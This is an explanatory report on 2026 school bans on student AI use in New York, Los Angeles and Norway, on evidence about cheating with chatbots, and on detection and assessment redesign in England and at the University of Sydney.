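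In a 2024 version with more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a more mixed effect on output. After the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners' gain is interesting for schools, but it was a gain in output, and nobody tested whether they had learned anything.

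The evasion matters more here. Italy's block covered every device in the country, including those at home, so it reached far more of people's AI use than a school filter can. Some users still got round it within days. Professionals with deadlines had strong reasons to make the effort and many schoolchildren would not bother, but a student needs no special tool to get round a school's block on a chatbot.

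### Three rules for the 2026–27 school year

The three systems wrote very different rules, although headlines called all of them bans.

| | New York City | Los Angeles | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest students | No generative AI from 2-K (age two) to Grade 8 | No generative AI | No AI "as a general rule" at ages 6 to 13 |
| Older students | Five approved tools for at most 50,000 high schoolers, plus career courses | Same block as for younger students | Cautious use under a teacher at 14 to 16; upper secondary students learn to use it |
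| Where it applies | Software used in school | District devices and accounts | Schoolwork |
| Exceptions | Disability, English learners, career courses | None reported | Pupils who need AI-based tools |
| Duration | One year | One year, pending a review | From late August 2026, with no end date reported |
| Enforcement | School staff and rules on buying software | Web filter | National recommendations to schools |

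### New York's moratorium

In March 2026 New York proposed much looser rules. The draft allowed uses such as brainstorming, organising and translation. It used a traffic-light system to sort uses by risk and put almost all student use under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents organised against it, and most of the City Council endorsed a pause, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a summary by the civic technology group BetaNYC. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, withdrew the draft and admitted that it "missed the mark."

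The city announced the moratorium on 2 September, eight days before the start of school. It affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The ban covers all generative AI that students use directly. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide a student's placement or promotion.

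The city can enforce the policy best on software it licenses. Officials said they would drop more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features. One is Amira, a reading tutor that children talk to. If a company can't switch the AI off, schools lose the whole program. The city had not published the list of programs when it announced the policy, and Chalkbeat noted that officials had not explained how much AI in a product they would accept.

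Some students can still use AI tools. For example, a student with severe cerebral palsy can type with software that tracks her eyes, and schools can use a translation app with families who are learning English. Federal and state law require schools to provide any technology written into a disabled student's education plan.

New York City Public Schools bans companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user, in every grade. High schools have five pilots of other AI tools. The district's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the expected time for each student, which for some tools differs slightly from the time in the press release.

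| Tool | What students do with it | Expected time for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence, in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step maths coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos their teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Work with applications made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
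| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a local problem over a semester | One period a week |

Each student can join only one pilot, and each high school can enter at most five classes. If 600,000 children are two-thirds of the system, the other third, about 300,000, are in high school, so the pilots can reach at most one in six high school students. All high school students take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Outside the pilots, career courses and the exceptions for disability and language, a 16-year-old in New York has little more access to AI at school than a 12-year-old.

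Mayor Zohran Mamdani stressed that none of the five tools is a chatbot. But Edia coaches students through a problem, as a chatbot can, so much of the difference is who sets the task and how long the student spends on it.

When a reporter asked whether students who used AI would be punished, Mamdani named no penalty and said that principals, superintendents and teachers would carry out the policy. So a student who uses AI on her phone in the corridor to answer a worksheet goes against the intent of the policy, but what happens to her depends on her school.

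### Los Angeles's block

Senior administrators in Los Angeles adopted the district's moratorium on their own authority, without a vote of the elected school board, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). They acted in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium on 2 September, at the first meeting of their AI committee. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to thank the district.

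The district enforces the block with Lightspeed, a web filter that stops school Chromebooks from opening any website or app it classes as an AI tool. Tablets have a similar filter. Dale (2026) reports that the filter also blocks AI on a student's own device if she is signed in to her district account. Blume reports instead that the district's technology chief told the committee the district could track AI use under a district account on a personal device. The filter may do both. A student who signs out can use any AI tool on her own device, and the district has no rule against using AI for schoolwork there.

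It is also unclear how long the block will last. Officials told the board that AI was blocked until further notice, but a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction applied to the 2026–27 school year, during a review of teaching uses and safeguards. The committee is to recommend a longer-term policy by the end of that year.

Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*, reported in November that Google would let schools use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. The district said it was reviewing the announcement. If the terms do not change, it would have to give up Google Search or relax its ban.

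Google's decision affects young children most because, according to Education Week (2026), Gemini is the only chatbot open to students of all ages through their schools. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for students, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. The teen version of ChatGPT runs on personal accounts, so a district can filter the site on its own laptops but cannot control the accounts.

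### Norway's recommendations

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced his government's rules on 19 June 2026, and they took effect with the new school year in late August. The South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) reports that pupils in the first seven grades, aged 6 to 13, should generally not use AI, and those aged 14 to 16 can use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision.

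The Norwegian government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, a news agency report. "Ban" is too strong a word for this, because Norwegian schools have advice to follow, while Los Angeles blocks students from opening the website. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said pupils who need AI-based tools will keep them. She added that AI can help with language teaching and individually adapted lessons, and that the directorate would look into this.

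Reports differ on Norway's rule for older students. Stan (2026), in *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, writes that students aged 17 and over are encouraged to use AI appropriately on their own. According to the Norwegian report, upper secondary students learn to use it well to prepare for further study and work. This version gives teachers a larger role and is closer to integrated use.

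In Norway, the idea of age-based rules also came out of a debate about cheating. Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*, a parliamentary committee paper, sets out proposals by three members of parliament for age-adapted AI guidelines, a secure browser in every school for written assessments, and changes to exams. The government's recommendations address only the first proposal, and they can do little about cheating without the other two.

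Denmark followed in November with national guidelines that, like Norway's, are not a prohibition. They advise against generative AI before Grade 7 and recommend using it in Grades 7 to 9 only where it helps students learn the subject. Under the guidelines, children in Grades 4 to 6 should learn about the technology without using it for schoolwork.

### The case for the bans

Støre and Mamdani both argued that children need to learn the basics before they use a tool that can do the basics for them. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use safely and a 16-year-old can learn to use. The Grade 4 loss in the calculator studies and the harm from the plain chatbot in Turkey both fit this argument.

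There is much less direct evidence on young children. The Turkish students were in high school and the Chinese ones in Grade 7 or above, so the losses in China support restricting AI for 13-year-olds but aren't evidence about 8-year-olds. Mamdani said that, apart from company-sponsored research, he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students. If he is right, that is a good reason not to buy the software yet, but it isn't evidence that the software does harm.

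Støre also pointed to falling results, and one in four Norwegian students reads below the OECD's minimum level. But scores across the OECD were already falling before chatbots.

A stronger argument for the bans, at least for software that schools provide, is privacy. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, opposes the bans but concedes this point, noting that a district can't lawfully pass a child's data to a company it has not assessed. Each tool needs a contract, an age check and a rule on how long the company keeps the data, and there are hundreds of tools, which change every month. A district with few lawyers may find that switching everything off is the only lawful option.

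New York's review of school software covers privacy and security, but not bias or whether the software helps children learn. The school system says it will add those checks. The privacy argument for a ban weakens if students move to free apps, because a child who opens a personal account at home gives her data to a company that has no agreement with her school.

Illingworth also grants that a ban treats every child in a school the same way. Without one, what a child gets depends on her teacher, her parents' confidence with AI and whether the family pays for a better version. A ban removes the differences between teachers but not those between families.

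A single rule is also easier to understand. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on AI. In the same poll, 55% said students mostly use it as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know. With a city-wide ban, teachers don't have to write their own rules and defend them to parents, and students don't face different rules in different classrooms.

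Supporters also want time to gather evidence. Brisport said researchers had studied phones for more than a decade before New York State banned them in schools, and he was glad the city had not waited as long with AI. Campaigners wanted a longer pause. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, a petition by Haimson, asked for two years. Mamdani chose one year so that the city could judge the results and then extend or amend the policy. But a year without AI in classrooms will produce evidence only if someone measures what changes.

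### The case against

The most obvious weakness is that a school ban doesn't stop students from using AI on homework. At the press conference, a reporter said students were using AI at home to cheat and asked what the city could do about it. Samuels answered that the city would help teachers respond and that talking to parents was important, as it had been with the phone ban. He may be right that a school ban leads some families to set their own rules, but in the American survey by Silver and colleagues, most parents reported that school phone rules had not changed their teenager's phone use outside school.

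The bans also remove supervised practice. Illingworth argues that a student whose only supervised access to AI was on a school device can still use AI on a phone, but without supervision. This matters most in Los Angeles, where even 17-year-olds have no approved tool. Norway still allows supervised use from age 14, and New York allows a small amount in its pilots.

How much students lose depends on what they were doing with AI in class, and neither American city had good figures on that. The Los Angeles block removes a harm if teenagers mostly used a chatbot to finish worksheets, but it removes the use that did best in the experiments if teachers mostly had them ask for explanations or criticise an AI's answer. New York switched off the AI in Amira, a reading tutor, along with everything else. Children have to do the reading themselves because they read aloud to Amira, so it resembles the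 tutor with guardrails in Turkey more than the plain chatbot.

Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, made a similar point to Walker, saying that students with special needs and those learning English gain a lot from technology that adapts lessons. The bans in New York and Norway include exceptions for some of these students. Whether the exceptions work will depend on how quickly a school can get a tool approved for a child who needs it.

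The technical objection to bans has grown stronger since 2023. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that keeping AI out is very difficult for a district because companies are building it into so many products. In Walker's example, Gemini's answers can appear when a student searches on a school Chromebook.

Illingworth compares the bans with American programmes that taught teenagers to abstain from sex. In a randomised trial of more than 2,000 teenagers, four such programmes had no effect on abstinence. The comparison is weak because those programmes relied on persuasion, while a web filter also stops students who have not been persuaded. It fits homework better, since a school that forbids AI at home can only try to persuade students not to use it.

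### What each system would have to record

By early December 2026, none of the three systems had published figures on the effects of its rules. New York was still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan for the pilots. The Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of parents, teachers, students and experts, will report on the policy in April 2027. The Los Angeles committee had meetings scheduled until the same month.

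New York, Los Angeles and Norway would first need a baseline figure like the one Denmark's education ministry has published. According to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026), 44% of the Grade 6 and 8 students in a ministry survey said they used AI for schoolwork, in lessons or at home. Of those, 23% used it to get answers without solving the task themselves, or about one in ten of all students surveyed. If the ministry repeats the survey in a year, it can see whether the share has fallen. Asking about lessons and home separately would also show whether AI use had shifted between the two.

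New York could compare its scores on the annual spring state tests for Grades 3 to 8 with those of similar districts in the state that did not ban AI. The phone studies used this method, called difference-in-differences. The coalition's April report will come too early to include the spring 2027 scores, so a decision based on test results would have to wait.

Even then, the city would struggle to say which rule had caused a change. It introduced limits on screen time in the same month, with no individual screens up to Grade 2 and a recommended 30 to 45 minutes a day from Grade 3 to 8. Less screen time could raise scores even if the AI ban had no effect. To separate the two, the city would need to know how much AI each school used before September, then check whether scores improved more in the schools that had used the most. The Florida phone study compared schools in this way, using phone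 data from before the ban. New York finished its list of AI products only in the summer of 2026, and the list does not show how often children used them.

The pilots would be easier to judge. Any high school can apply, and the city reviews each application. If more schools apply than the 50,000 places allow, the city could choose among them by lottery, which would amount to a randomised trial. If officials pick the best applications instead, they will probably pick well-run schools, whose students would have done well anyway. The effects may also be small, because a student who uses Quill for 15 minutes in each of 36 school weeks spends nine hours on it in a year.

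Los Angeles has the best data on use at school. Its filter records app use to the second, and the district plans to show these records to families, teachers and the board. If the district kept last year's logs, it can calculate how much the block reduced AI use at school. To measure use at home, it would need a survey, preferably anonymous, since students have little reason to admit to their school that they use chatbots for homework.

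Students under 13 can also serve as a comparison group, because the city's old rule already barred them from using AI tools before September and the moratorium changed the rule only for older students. If the block helps, 13-year-olds should do better relative to 12-year-olds than they did in earlier years. The screen-time limits complicate this comparison too, because the district is phasing them in at different times for different ages.

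Norway has less control over what its schools do, so its policy could be easier to study. Municipalities run the country's primary schools, and some will follow the recommendations more closely or sooner than others. Researchers could compare schools' results in the national tests, which pupils take each autumn in Grades 5, 8 and 9, if they know which schools changed their practices. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), a report for the education directorate, describes school leaders' experience of AI in the months before the announcement. The report is a starting point, but school leaders know little about how pupils use chatbots at home, so Norway would have to ask them too.

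The autumn 2027 tests will be the first held after the recommendations have been in effect for a full year. PISA, the test Støre cited, will next take place in 2029.

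## Cheating on unsupervised work before and after chatbots

When a student writes an essay at home, the only restriction is usually her teacher's rule, if there is one. Students broke such rules long before ChatGPT. A rule against AI in homework can therefore fail because students ignore it, or because they obey it and go back to copying from friends.

### Cheating before 2022

*High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (Piedmont Exedra, 2024) reports that about 64% of more than 70,000 American high school students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 said they had cheated on a test. Denise Pope of Stanford, who has tracked cheating for two decades, told Toppo in *The End of Homework?* (2026) that copying a classmate's homework was the form of cheating students admitted to most often. In a 2019 survey by Challenge Success, a nonprofit Pope co-founded, 21 to 30% of students said they had paraphrased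 or copied a few sentences without attribution in the past month, as Phi Delta Kappan reports.

The internet made copying easier well before chatbots did. Glass and Kang (2020), in *Fewer students are benefiting from doing their homework*, followed more than 2,000 American college students over eleven years, comparing their homework and exam answers on the same material. The share who gained nothing in the exam from getting the homework right rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. Students who said they had copied their homework answers did not benefit from the homework. Homework marks had therefore begun to diverge from exam marks years before ChatGPT, so a gap between them is not by itself a sign of AI use.

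### Laws against selling essays

Some students bought essays from firms known as essay mills, which Australia outlawed in September 2020 and England outlawed in 2022. Both laws punish the seller and leave universities to discipline students. The laws are an earlier test of displacement, because students who lose one supplier can look for another.

Australian law makes it an offence to provide, arrange or advertise a cheating service, with penalties of up to two years in prison or a fine of about A$100,000. Times Higher Education reported that several well-known essay mills had stopped operating there by November 2020. The higher education regulator, TEQSA, then had internet providers block the sites that remained. Australians had been visiting the first 40 blocked sites about 450,000 times a month, according to TEQSA. A March 2023 presentation to INQAAHE (2023), an international network of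 quality agencies, reported that more than 150 sites had been blocked and that they accounted for about 70% of Australian traffic to cheating sites. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* reports that the total later reached 475.

The 70% figure covers only the sites that used to get the traffic, so it does not show how many of those visitors gave up and how many found another seller. The regulator knew of about 3,000 cheating sites, 600 of which targeted students in Australia, so many remained. Academic Jobs (2026), a recruitment site and a weaker source than the regulator, describes sellers moving to email, social media and class chat groups, and more recently onto campuses.

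Enforcement was harder in England. The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* covers anyone who completes all or part of an assignment for a student, and the Department for Education (2022) explains that the advertising offence applies even if no student sees the advertisement. But most essay mills are abroad. Times Higher Education quoted an expert who expected few prosecutions, and it reported that Australia had by then obtained only one court injunction against a foreign firm. Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity researcher at Imperial College London, told The PIE News that essay mills were still operating after the English law passed.

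The laws may also have had little effect on demand. *Study casts doubt on whether anti-cheating laws work* (Times Higher Education, 2021) describes an international survey by Deakin University researchers in which some students had others do their work even though they believed, often wrongly, that this was illegal.

An essay mill has a website to block and an owner to prosecute, but a student using an ordinary chatbot needs neither a seller nor money. Eric Cosyn, one of the researchers on the American maths platform study, told Toppo that the cost of taking a shortcut is now zero.

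### Surveys of American high schools

Pope, Victor Lee and colleagues surveyed students at three American high schools about cheating before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and again afterwards. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) reports that overall cheating stayed fairly stable, though some kinds of cheating changed. Early figures in Spector (2023) show that 60 to 70% of students reported cheating before ChatGPT, and about the same share did afterwards.

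That result describes 2023, when few teenagers used chatbots for school. A follow-up, Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (February 2026), surveyed 4,354 students at six schools and again found no change in cheating patterns. The survey took place about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so its data are nearly as old as the first study's.

Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares the nonprofit's larger, more recent surveys, which covered 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the 2024–25 school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating stayed level. Fewer students worked together when told to work alone, slightly fewer copied someone else's homework, and slightly more used AI as an unauthorised aid. In the latest study that Toppo describes, of nearly 30,000 students, 32.7%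 had copied homework in the past month and 32.8% had used AI when not allowed to.

The fall in copying only partly supports Pope's conclusion that students are swapping one shortcut for another. Copying has declined a little, while unauthorised AI use has risen from nothing in 2022 to a third of students. If AI had simply replaced copying, copying should have fallen much further. It is more likely that many students who already cheated now also cheat with AI. The third who copy and the third who use AI may be largely the same people, but if they hardly overlap, almost two-thirds of students do one or the other.

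These surveys also count the students who cheat, not the assignments they cheat on. Suppose 20 students in a class of 30 each copy one of their four monthly assignments, and a year later the same 20 have a chatbot do all four. The share who cheat is 67% in both years, but the number of outsourced assignments has risen from 20 to 80 a month. The share can therefore stay stable despite a large loss of practice, such as the fall in practice time that Rismanchian and colleagues measured.

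In a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers, nearly 60% said students at their school use chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). They were judging their classmates, so the figure partly reflects rumour.

### What students admit

A survey on cheating works only if students recognise what they did as cheating and are willing to say so. According to Phi Delta Kappan, Challenge Success avoids relying on students' own definitions of cheating by asking about specific acts without using the word. Its AI question is harder to word neutrally, because it asks about "unauthorized" help and many students are unsure what is authorised. A college sophomore told Fortune (2025) that she did not know whether having ChatGPT summarise her reading or outline her essays was cheating. Pope's team finds that many high school students see asking a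 chatbot as no different from asking a parent or tutor.

Some students know the rule but misjudge whether they have followed it. In *It's OK Because* (2026), researchers interviewed students about AI in academic writing and compared their essays with their chat logs. A few students thought AI was acceptable as long as they did not paste its text, but their essays appeared to contain pasted text. Two of them had not realised this.

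Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many students have cheated, including those who would hide it. They give half the students a list of harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus "I have cheated with ChatGPT". Each student reports only how many statements are true of her, so nobody can tell whether she has confessed. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.74, the difference implies that about 24% of the second group have cheated with ChatGPT.

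Nguyen and Goto ran a list experiment with nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter on academic cheating. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating with ChatGPT, while the estimate from the list experiment was 23.7%. The newsletter also cites Australian research in which students admitted to buying essays two and a half times as often when they had an incentive to be truthful.

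The largest survey of college students also used an indirect method. In spring 2024, Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities, and they published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Chirikov told Kapoor of UC Berkeley that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. In *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Chan and Brownell object that the question covered only handing in AI-generated content as one's own, so a biology student who had a chatbot answer her multiple-choice homework would not have counted. They also call the data obsolete, and Chirikov said the survey feels like it is from a past life.

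The figures are much higher when researchers watch students work. In an earlier study, Rismanchian and other colleagues tracked how 70 undergraduates did their coursework. Between 41% and 70% of them, depending on the measure, had a chatbot do most of the work at least once, and 20% relied on one heavily for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it.

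| Students | What researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese undergraduates, 2023 | Cheated with ChatGPT, asked directly | 9.6% |
| The same students | Cheated with ChatGPT, list experiment | 23.7% |
| AI users at American research universities, 2024 | Handed in AI content as their own, asked indirectly | At least 9% |
| American undergraduates, 2025 | Used AI to write full essays | 19% |
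| American high school students, reported in 2026 | Used AI as an unauthorised aid in the past month | 32.8% |
| Undergraduates in the observation study | Chatbot did most of the work at least once | 41–70% |

The 2025 figure comes from an Inside Higher Ed and Generation Lab poll described in *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (Gaines, 2026). The rows cover different acts in different countries, so they do not show a trend. Students probably cheat at least as much as they report. If a school surveys its students before and after a ban, part of any drop in reported cheating will likely come from students admitting less.

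### Marks in courses open to AI

Grades can provide evidence of cheating that doesn't depend on students admitting it. If students have chatbots do their work, grades should rise in courses assessed by take-home work but not in courses assessed by in-person exams.

In *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) studied about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They classified a course as open to AI if at least 40% of its grade came from work such as essays and take-home exams, and as closed if at most 10% did. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the open courses rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the closed ones, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%.

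They also checked whether the students had learned more. Those who had AI available in their first-year courses did about a point better in second-year courses that were open to AI. In second-year courses that were closed to it, they did no better than earlier students, and possibly slightly worse.

In a Texas study, Chirikov found 13 percentage points more A grades in courses heavy in writing and coding. Chirikov also checked courses with many oral presentations, which a chatbot can't give, and grades there did not rise.

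The most thorough study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found less. It used records of 138,386 students at the University of Michigan from 2016 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to work out from syllabuses how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work. They fixed that share at its 2019 level so that changes instructors made to their assessment after ChatGPT would not affect the comparison.

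The pandemic made the comparison difficult, because it had already changed grades in courses with a lot of take-home work. AI had no detectable effect on grades if that change had worn off by 2023, and raised them slightly if it had lasted. Either way, the researchers could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on the four-point scale, less than half the step from B− to B. Students' pre-college test scores predicted their grades in take-home courses as accurately as before.

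Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think the Israeli evidence is weaker than it looks. Courses in that study could switch between the open and closed groups from year to year, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only courses that stayed in one group. They also argue that all three studies found small effects and differ mainly in how alarmed the researchers are. Their own sample comes from a syllabus archive that leaves out computer science, business and nursing. This omission matters because business, maths and computer science made up about a third of the courses in the Texas study, and coding is one of the things chatbots do best.

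We would also expect small average effects where most students already get high marks. The average in the Israeli courses open to AI was already 90 out of 100, so a student who would have got 92 for her own essay could hand in a chatbot's and learn nothing, and her mark would rise only slightly. Students in such courses can therefore outsource a good deal of work without changing average grades much. Grades also can't show how much of this outsourcing broke a rule, because some instructors allow AI. Comparing supervised with unsupervised work by similar students, as the study of the American maths placement test did, gives clearer evidence of outsourcing.

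### Detecting AI in finished work

Teachers are poor at spotting AI. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the University of Reading in England. The researchers invented 33 psychology students and submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to exams that real students took at home. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the AI submissions and gave them marks about half a grade boundary higher on average than those of real students. The AI did worse than students only in the final-year module. The newer models students use now write better, which makes them harder to catch by quality alone.

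Detection software has improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when a "humanizer" program had rewritten the AI text to look human. They tested it on passages such as news articles and reviews. An essay that mixes a student's own sentences with a chatbot's is harder to classify. Chirikov calls the contest between detectors and humanizers a cat-and-mouse game. Some students interviewed for *It's OK Because* ran their drafts through a detector before handing them in.

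The reliability of a flag from AI-detection software depends on how many students cheat as well as on the software's accuracy. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of AI essays and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If 200 out of 1,000 essays are by AI, it flags 180 correctly and 8 wrongly, so about 4% of the flagged essays are honest. If only 50 are by AI, it flags 45 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about 17% are honest. An honest student who hands in 40 pieces of work, each with a separate 1% risk of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once.

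A school that punishes based on a detector's flag alone will therefore punish some honest students, and these errors may affect some groups more than others. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* allows Pangram's result only as one piece of supporting information in a process that people lead. Plagiarism was easier to prove because a teacher could put the copied source beside the essay, while a chatbot's answer has no source to find.

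Detection is even harder for work that isn't prose. A correct answer to a maths problem looks the same whoever solved it. Teachers could once set tasks that were awkward to paste into a chatbot, such as the graph problems in the maths platform study, but Rismanchian and colleagues warn that this protection is temporary because AI agents can now control a web browser. An agent signed in as the student could open an online course, move the points on the graph, take the quizzes and submit the answers, and the platform's records would look as if the student had done the work. This is a particular problem for courses that run entirely online, where no teacher sees the student work.

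### What a rule against AI can enforce

A rule can still lower AI use even if it is poorly enforced. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College, asked students how likely they would be to use AI under different policies. With unrestricted use, 52.5% said likely or extremely likely, compared with 40.9% if they had to cite it. An outright ban also lowered the figure, though some students said they would use AI anyway. These are stated intentions, and students may use AI more than they say they would.

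Records from a programming course support the same conclusion. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares semesters when the course banned AI with one when students could use it but had to explain their code in interviews. Software logged every time a student pasted text into her program. Pasting rose once AI was allowed, so the ban had prevented some AI use. But students also pasted a good deal under the ban, and the researchers infer that much of it came from AI, though they can't say how much because the software doesn't record the source of pasted text.

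Teachers can make a rule easier to enforce by banning things they can see in submitted work. One instructor quoted in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) lets students use only programming techniques taught in the course, so a submission breaks the rule if it contains a command the course didn't cover. This catches careless cheaters but misses those who delete such commands, and it penalizes students who learned them from a book. Many of the instructors in that study gave up on detection and moved to paper exams.

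Asking students to declare their AI use is a gentler option. Toppo reports that the school district in Laguna Beach, California, found that its AI policies had teachers hunting for cheats and students feeling guilty. The district built a tool in which students state how they used AI on each assignment, and its surveys suggest that they mostly answer honestly. But college instructors interviewed for *Editrail* (2026) said that students who were free to use AI as long as they cited it still did not disclose it. The difference may be that Laguna Beach students trust the school not to punish them, but the district's evidence is again self-reported by students.

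One of the *Editrail* instructors called a ban unfair because students who respect it end up behind those who don't. This is most true when the work counts toward the grade. A student who obeys the ban on homework that doesn't count loses only time and gets the practice, but if homework is 40% of the grade, she competes with classmates who submit chatbot-written essays that her teacher usually can't identify. A ban on AI in unsupervised work can make the teacher's expectations clear, persuade some students to comply, and give the school grounds to act when a student confesses or leaves plain evidence. But a teacher, or a university reading the transcript, can't rely on the ban to be sure that the student did the work.

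## Moving marks into supervised exams

A school that can't tell who wrote an essay at home can stop giving marks for it and grade only supervised work. This restricts AI only in work that counts toward grades, so students can still use chatbots for all their homework. England moved most school marks into exams several years before ChatGPT, while the University of Sydney redesigned its assessment because of AI.

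### Coursework in England

Students in England usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. Independent exam boards run both, and the regulator, Ofqual, decides how much of each grade can come from coursework. Coursework is part of what Ofqual calls "non-exam assessment", which also includes tasks a chatbot can't do for a student, such as a French speaking test or a dance performance.

New versions of these qualifications, which schools began teaching between 2015 and 2018, cut coursework in many subjects. The table shows how much of the grade came from non-exam assessment before and after the change, according to *Summary of changes to GCSEs from 2015* and *Summary of changes to AS and A levels from 2015*.

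| Subject | GCSE, before | GCSE, after | A level, before | A level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 40% | None | 40% | 20% |
| English literature | 25% | None | 40% | 20% |
| History | 25% | None | 20% | 20% |
| Geography | 25% | None | None | 20% |
| Biology | 25% | None | 20% | None |
| French | 60% | 25% | 30–40% | 30% |

AI played no part in these cuts. The regulators had decided to keep only the coursework needed to assess skills that an exam can't validly test, as they explain in *Statement from the qualification regulators on changes to GCSEs*. In the sciences, according to Ofqual's *Applied requirements for GCSE assessments*, schools were running controlled assessment (coursework done partly under supervision in class) in ways that made the marks unreliable.

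Coursework still counts for a fifth of the A-level history grade. If a chatbot raises a student's coursework mark from 60 to 90, her overall mark rises by 6 points out of 100, which is more than half a grade if grades are ten points apart.

### Ofqual's warnings in 2026

A student who hands in AI-generated work as her own commits malpractice under exam board rules and can lose the whole qualification. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) advises teachers who suspect AI use to ask the student to explain her thinking and how she did the work. If they still have doubts, it advises them to start a formal malpractice case.

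Few cases get that far. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (Ofqual, 2025) reports 100 cases of AI plagiarism among nearly 1.4 million students in summer 2025, up from 85 cases the year before. Vocational qualifications usually rely more on coursework, and FE Week (2026) reports 320 AI cases in those that count towards school league tables.

These figures reflect detection more than how many students use AI. Markers in the University of Reading trial missed almost all the chatbot-written answers. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, wrote in March in the *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) that detected cases remained relatively low but that teachers were worried about the real extent of AI use. He asked the boards for stricter checks that coursework is the student's own.

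Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) advises exam boards on which assessments are most at risk. Long answers written unsupervised over several weeks are easier to fake than a live performance or a physical object. A task tied to a particular data set may be harder for a chatbot, though this protection weakens as chatbots improve. Ofqual advises boards to consider removing or replacing an assessment if nothing else works.

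Bauckham extended the warning to V levels, new vocational qualifications due to start in 2027. He promised "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in them, and pointed to University College London's law school, which is moving to more in-person assessment (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

The clearest sign that England might cut coursework came on 18 November, when Bauckham said in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that the regulator would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. Ofqual had not published the proposals by early December, so England has not yet decided to cut any coursework because of AI.

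Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026) sets out plans for the first group of new GCSEs, which schools will teach from 2029. Every subject in the group would rely wholly on exams except art and design, which would have none, and the spoken part of English language. This mostly continues the existing arrangement. Ofqual would avoid coursework even for fieldwork, which a new GCSE in natural history would test through exam questions worth 20% of the marks.

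### The University of Sydney's two lanes

Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman of the University of Sydney set out a different plan in *What to do about assessments if we can't out-design or out-run AI?* (2023). They argued that teachers can't reliably detect AI in unsupervised work, and that new models can soon do tasks designed to defeat them. They also wanted students to learn to use AI well, which a general ban prevents.

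One proposal divides assessments into two lanes. In the secure lane, staff supervise students in person, as in exams, in-class tests and oral exams, to establish what each student can do. In the open lane, students can use AI, and teachers help them use it to learn.

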